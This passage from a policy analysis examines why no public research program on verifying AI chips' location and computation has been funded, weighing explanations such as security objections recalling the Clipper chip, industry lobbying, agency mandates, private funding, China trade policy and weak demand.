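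Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" offers a better opening. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on November 30 that Britain would seek the agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the compact's four principles, one of which is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing risks. Interviews, documents and tests of AI models could satisfy that principle for a cooperative company, but a training limit agreed between rival states would probably require checks on chips as well.

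The announcement cites £500 million in the Budget for testing advanced AI, cyber defenses, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but includes no request for research on chip verification. Milton's project would cost 2% of the £500 million, though ministers would have to decide that it counted as testing AI. AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and could use them to specify what evidence a government should accept from another country's chips.

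## Why no dedicated research program has been funded

As of December 5, 2026, no US agency appears to have publicly announced a research program on AI chip verification. The Defense Department pays for a few related parts, such as the GUARD module for troops, and Britain's ARIA commissioned a design study of FlexHEGs. But neither government has announced a program to build and test chips that can prove where they are or what they have computed.

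A secret program could exist. DARPA's *Bordeaux* (2026), a March call for proposals, seeks research on "cyber security, artificial intelligence (AI) models, and AI hardware." DARPA expects to make several awards and run the program for three years, but only people with top-secret clearance and special permission may read the technical details. The public part describes the subject as "cyber security performance in AI," which doesn't sound like chip verification. Even if Bordeaux did include chip verification, it would differ from what the think tanks proposed, because DARPA excludes foreign organizations and secret results cannot help NIST write a public standard or reassure a foreign buyer.

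No official appears to have publicly explained why there is no open program, so every explanation involves some guesswork. The documents mostly record arguments about the Chip Security Act, and arguments against requiring a feature do not always apply to researching it.

### The back-door objection and the Clipper chip

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington policy group, objected that the act could make American chips less secure. The US government, hospitals and allied armies buy the same chips as riskier customers. An attacker who found a flaw in the tracking feature might learn where the most sensitive machines are. If the feature could also disable chips, an option in the bill's study of stronger mechanisms, the attacker might shut those machines down. Older chips could keep such flaws even after Congress or Commerce updated the rules.

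The group's main precedent is the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt voice and data. Each chip had its own key, and NIST and the Treasury Department were each to hold half of it. With every call, the chip sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Police with a warrant could identify the chip from this field, obtain both halves of its key, and decrypt the conversation.

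In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the receiving chip tested this field with a checksum only 16 bits long. That allows just 65,536 values, so a computer could try random fields until one passed, typically in under an hour. Callers could then use the chip's strong encryption with a fake field that was useless to the police. Blaze's attack therefore blocked access through the back door, although the Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes the flaw as giving outsiders that access. The attack is a better precedent for smugglers fooling a location check than for hackers breaking into honest customers' machines.

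The back door was still dangerous, because anyone who stole both halves of the keys could have listened to calls. A location check needs no such store of secrets, since the landmark operator keeps only public keys. A thief who copied them could not imitate a chip or read its data. The operator's record of chip locations would be sensitive, but Dorsey (2026) argues in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that a timing check can confirm a location without sending any other customer data.

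*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that AI chips have no internet connection of their own, and that many data centers sit behind firewalls or are deliberately cut off from outside networks. CSIS presents this as a weakness, because a chip that doesn't respond to a ping hasn't necessarily been smuggled. It also protects honest owners, who can block or inspect the traffic because the host computer has to pass on each ping. The firmware that handles the ping could still contain a flaw, which is a reason to keep it small and let outsiders try to attack it.

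The proposed mechanisms also differ from Clipper in their openness. The government kept Clipper's cipher secret until 1998. CNAS argued that well-designed mechanisms don't need secret monitoring or back doors, but warned that rushing them out without research and testing could force a hard choice between security and usability.

The objection justifies testing a feature before requiring it, so it is a poor reason not to fund the tests. CSIS, which shares many of the concerns, wants NIST to lead an independent review of feasibility before any mandate. The objection did influence the legislation, at least in that later drafts disclaimed any instruction to require kill switches. No public document shows that it stopped a research proposal, and the idea that an official might fear headlines about a new Clipper chip is a guess.

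### Foreign buyers and industry lobbying

CSIS gives more weight to a commercial worry, that foreign customers will see American chips as instruments of American policy. It compares the chips to the F-35 fighter jet, purchases of which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or dropped, partly over concern that the US could control the plane through its software. CSIS thinks chipmakers in Europe and Israel could gain customers by appearing neutral, even if their products were no better.

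According to CSIS, chipmakers worry mainly about trust. The cost of the feature is a minor concern. CSIS puts the cost of designing a leading AI chip at more than $500 million, and the firmware for location checks would add less than 0.2% to that.

In September 2026, trade groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council made a broader version of the argument to congressional leaders. They wrote that "merely creating the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American technology does harm, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). If that is right, research could do harm too. A DARPA project to put locks on commercial chips might alarm foreign buyers years before any such chip went on sale. It might also alarm them more than a NIST project would, because DARPA is part of the Defense Department.

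There is little evidence of how many sales chipmakers would lose by adding a tracking feature. The F-35 is an imperfect comparison, since CSIS also cites rising costs and a desire for independence as reasons for buyers' second thoughts. No European or Israeli company sells AI chips on a scale close to Nvidia's. Even without a US tracking law, Chinese buyers already distrust American chips, and Nvidia's business in China is small. Roll Call reports that H200 sales there brought in less than 1% of the company's data-center revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

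Nvidia's conduct also weakens the objection. In November it required many foreign cloud providers to run software that reports where its chips are. It probably would not have done this voluntarily if it had expected to lose most of its customers. But Nvidia was under heavy pressure. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* notes that the announcement came just before its chief executive had to answer questions in Congress about how its chips had reached China.

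Industry lobbying against the act is well documented, though the sums are less clear. In December 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* described an effort costing nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel and a longtime board member of the Semiconductor Industry Association, helped direct the association's lobbying. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, found that Nvidia's own team reported spending $4.97 million in 2025. Pritchard could not trace $3.7 million of the CBS total, so the public filings do not confirm the $10.5 million figure, though the gap may have a simple explanation.

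Other totals cover several companies and every subject they lobby on. In *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, counted about $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together in the third quarter of 2026. That was 22% more than in the second quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. In *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, Stan (2026) reported $3.17 million for OpenAI and Anthropic in the second quarter, with Anthropic alone ahead of Nvidia. These accounts are hard to reconcile, because subtracting Stan's figure from POGO's second-quarter total leaves almost $3 million for Nvidia, and Anthropic would have had to spend nearly all of the $3.17 million to exceed that. POGO may have included payments to outside lobbying firms that Stan left out.

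Federal disclosure forms list the bills a company lobbied on but not how much it spent on each, so they cannot show what anyone spent lobbying on the Chip Security Act, let alone on research funding.

Both sides also have money behind them. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic was leaving the Information Technology Industry Council over the issue. Roll Call calls Anthropic the notable exception among the major AI companies whose trade groups were fighting the bills.

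Lobbying does not easily explain the lack of a research program, because the industry fought hardest against the product mandate, which is the measure that has advanced furthest. A $30 million research program would threaten Nvidia much less, and the trade groups had asked for a technical review before any legislation. They may have reduced the need for research by helping to weaken the bill, for instance by asking for the option to use inspections, but the published drafts do not show who requested that option.

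### No agency with both the need and the money

BIS needs better verification more than any other agency, but it runs no laboratories and has trouble paying for its existing work. DARPA could pay for the research but would not use the result. When one department has the need and another has the budget, a senior official usually has to coordinate them, and the Action Plan did not assign anyone to do so.

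DARPA's procedures make this worse. The agency develops prototypes and hands them to a "transition partner," an organization that will put them to use. In the Bordeaux solicitation, it asks bidders to explain how well their approach would work in the partner's operations. For an Army project, the partner is the Army. A tamper-evident AI chip would need Nvidia to make it and BIS to give Nvidia a reason to, and neither has promised to do so.

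DARPA also chooses projects for military needs. Defense One describes the purpose of its $78 million OPTIMA program as advanced computing in remote battlefield conditions. However, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) explains that some problems important to national security get little attention because private industry sees no immediate commercial use for them, and that reasoning would fit chip verification very well. DARPA plans to revisit AI Forge's list of 15 research challenges every six months, so it could add one on verifying hardware without setting up a new program.

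The semiconductor center in CNAS's proposal lost its operator in 2025. CNAS had wanted that operator, the nonprofit Natcast, to coordinate the work. In August 2025, eight months after the proposal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the department was taking back up to $7.4 billion meant for Natcast. He argued that the Biden administration had set up the nonprofit unlawfully, and he gave NIST control of the funds.

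The Commerce Department still had money and went on to fund other semiconductor research, including the awards to SandboxAQ and Diraq. Natcast's troubles help explain why one plan did not go ahead, but not why NIST, which now controls the funds, has not taken up the idea.

The agencies' stated duties and budgets are good evidence that chip verification research has no natural home, which is a real obstacle. But it can be overcome. DARPA, the National Science Foundation and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked together on AI Forge after the White House instructed them to.

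### Existing tools and private money

Supporters of the Chip Security Act have an incentive to describe the technology as ready. The bill limits its requirements to what is feasible, so a supporter who called for years of research would seem to concede the industry's complaint that the methods are untested. Dorsey, writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supports the bill, argues that the tools exist and only a requirement to use them is missing.

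Opponents of the bill say the technology is unproven, and a successful research program would remove that argument. They have asked for reviews and consultations, which cost less and take time. Neither side gains much in the debate over the bill by demanding a funded program. This is an inference from their incentives, though it fits both sides' public statements.

The two approaches can be pursued together. CNAS recommended using simple location checks immediately while funding research on mechanisms for higher-stakes purposes, and Huizenga's June amendment attempts a version of this without new money. Members of Congress may have treated locating chips, the easier problem, as the whole problem. Nvidia's software makes that mistake easier because someone can now show them a map of 100,000 located GPUs, and there is no equally vivid way to show how long the GPUs' keys would resist extraction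 in an adversary's laboratory.

Private donors have funded some of the work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant for FlexHEGs and Longview's planned awards total $6.1 million to $14.1 million, or 20% to 47% of IFP's estimate for a prototype. These percentages overstate the donors' contribution to a prototype, because the money was spread over several projects and Longview's figure was only a plan. But IFP thought private money could pay for the whole prototype, so an official could reasonably wait to see what the donors achieve.

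Donors can pay engineers and red teams, but they cannot provide intelligence agencies' specialists, write a federal standard, or promise that BIS will accept the result. They may also change their priorities after a year or two, which is a problem for work tied to chip manufacturing schedules. Still, an early donor-funded prototype would make it easier for a DARPA program manager to argue for a larger investment. No public document shows an agency declining to fund verification because donors were already doing so.

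### The White House and China

President Trump's trade policy gave the administration an obvious reason to avoid new tracking features while it was approving chip sales to China. There is also some evidence of industry influence on the Commerce Department, which contains both BIS and NIST and would have had to act. CBS News' sources said that Teter spoke several times a day with officials, including Lutnick. Senators planned to question Lutnick about the China sales, according to Scripps News' *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026).

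Those contacts were about selling chips and do not show that anybody discussed verification research. The White House disputes that it has been weak on export controls, and a spokesman told Roll Call that the administration has the most rigorous controls in modern history. BIS imposed major new limits in November 2026, and Huizenga credited the administration with technical help on the Chip Security Act.

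Timing is a bigger problem for this explanation. The Biden administration had a full year in office after CNAS and RAND published their designs in January 2024. It tightened chip controls during that year but did not announce a research program either. Trade policy may have prolonged the delay after January 2025, but something else must explain the earlier inaction.

The policy could also strengthen the case for research, because legal sales to China increase officials' need to distinguish permitted chips and uses from forbidden ones.

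### Little demand for the harder checks

No international agreement limits AI training, so nobody has yet had to prove what an AI chip computed to comply with one. CNAS mentioned such agreements in 2024 only as a possible future use for chip verification. The November 2026 remote-access rule created a domestic need for evidence about workloads, but only weeks ago, and BIS accepts other kinds of evidence. Agencies can always find other projects whose results someone already needs.

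O'Gara and colleagues anticipated this argument and replied that research must begin before the demand does, because hardware takes so long to reach the market. DARPA has followed that logic before. In 1959, then called ARPA, it began Project Vela, which developed seismometers and satellites to detect nuclear explosions. Four years later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The treaty still allowed underground tests, partly because governments could not agree on how to verify a ban on them.

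Project Vela weakens the claim that verification is outside DARPA's role. But when Vela began, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were already negotiating a nuclear test ban, and the US president wanted to know whether one could be verified. There is no comparable negotiation over AI today. The United States and China have so far agreed to discuss AI risks and report incidents, but they have not proposed a limit that inspectors would have to check. Serious negotiations over training limits would probably do more for research funding than another think-tank report.

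### How much each cause explains

| Explanation | What documents show | What is inferred | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back doors | Objections to the mandate | Fear of controversy among research officials | Weak |
| Lost sales and lobbying | Organized opposition to the bill | Less demand for research because the bill became weaker | Weak to moderate |
| No natural home | Agencies' separate duties, and Natcast's loss of funds | Each agency left the work to others | Strong |
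| Existing tools and private money | The feasibility limit, Nvidia's software and private grants | Congress saw no need for research | Moderate to strong |
| China policy | Chip sales and close contact with Nvidia | Officials avoided the subject to protect trade | Moderate, after January 2025 only |
| Weak demand | No agreement that requires workload checks | Agencies preferred projects with a customer | Moderate to strong |

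The ratings in the last column are judgments about how well each cause explains the lack of a program, and new evidence, such as a leaked memo, could change them. The causes reinforce one another. BIS is more likely to find a research partner if it can point to a legal duty that existing tools cannot meet, but it has no such duty while the law requires only location verification and allows inspections for that purpose.

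A simpler explanation is that the proposed program is small and new. Agencies turn down many good ideas, and getting $30 million for an unfamiliar subject requires an official willing to spend a few years on it. DARPA in particular depends on individual program managers, and none may have taken up chip verification yet. If so, hiring one interested program manager could matter more than addressing most of the causes in the table.

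### What the Chip Security Act would change

If the act became law, it would solve half of the institutional problem by making Commerce responsible for chip verification, but Commerce would still need money and technical partners. Foreign distrust would remain and might grow. The White House would have less freedom to ignore verification, though it could still choose the mildest methods. The act would create no demand for proof of training unless Commerce decided to study it under the general clause on preventing unauthorized use.

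The security objection would also remain, but it would give researchers an argument for funding. According to CSIS, the draft it examined would make the Secretary of Commerce ensure that required mechanisms do not introduce exploitable vulnerabilities. Doing this properly would take testing, which would need to be funded.

Whether companies do more research would depend largely on how Commerce writes the rule, which would create demand for research only if it rewarded results better than the minimum. As an example with invented figures, if a chipmaker's customers had 500 sites and the rule required two $10,000 inspections a year at each, inspections would cost $10 million a year. If Commerce let sites with tamper-evident chips have one inspection every two years, the cost would fall to $2.5 million. The chipmaker could save $7.5 million a year and recover the cost of a $30 million prototype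 in four years, although fitting the design into a product would cost more and older chips would still need frequent inspections. If Commerce required two inspections a year regardless of the chip, the chipmaker would save nothing by developing a better one.

The Chip Security Act's first requirement is limited to methods that already work, so it does not push chipmakers to invent new ones. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 did push carmakers to invent. Congress required them to cut certain exhaust emissions by about 90% within a few years, before they had a practical way to do it. Carmakers protested and won some delays, but by 1975 they were fitting catalytic converters to most new American cars.

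A mandate could even displace research. Chipmakers would assign their security engineers to meeting the deadline, and Commerce's few technical staff would spend the first year writing the rule. Members of Congress could tell voters they had dealt with smuggling and move on. Once companies had built inspection teams and software around the first rule, they would have reason to resist a second rule that made their investment obsolete.

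The opposite could happen if the first rule visibly failed. If a smuggler evaded the pings, or many registered chips went missing, Congress would have a specific problem to pay someone to solve. An agency willing to request the money could base its budget request on the research directions that Commerce would identify under Huizenga's June text.
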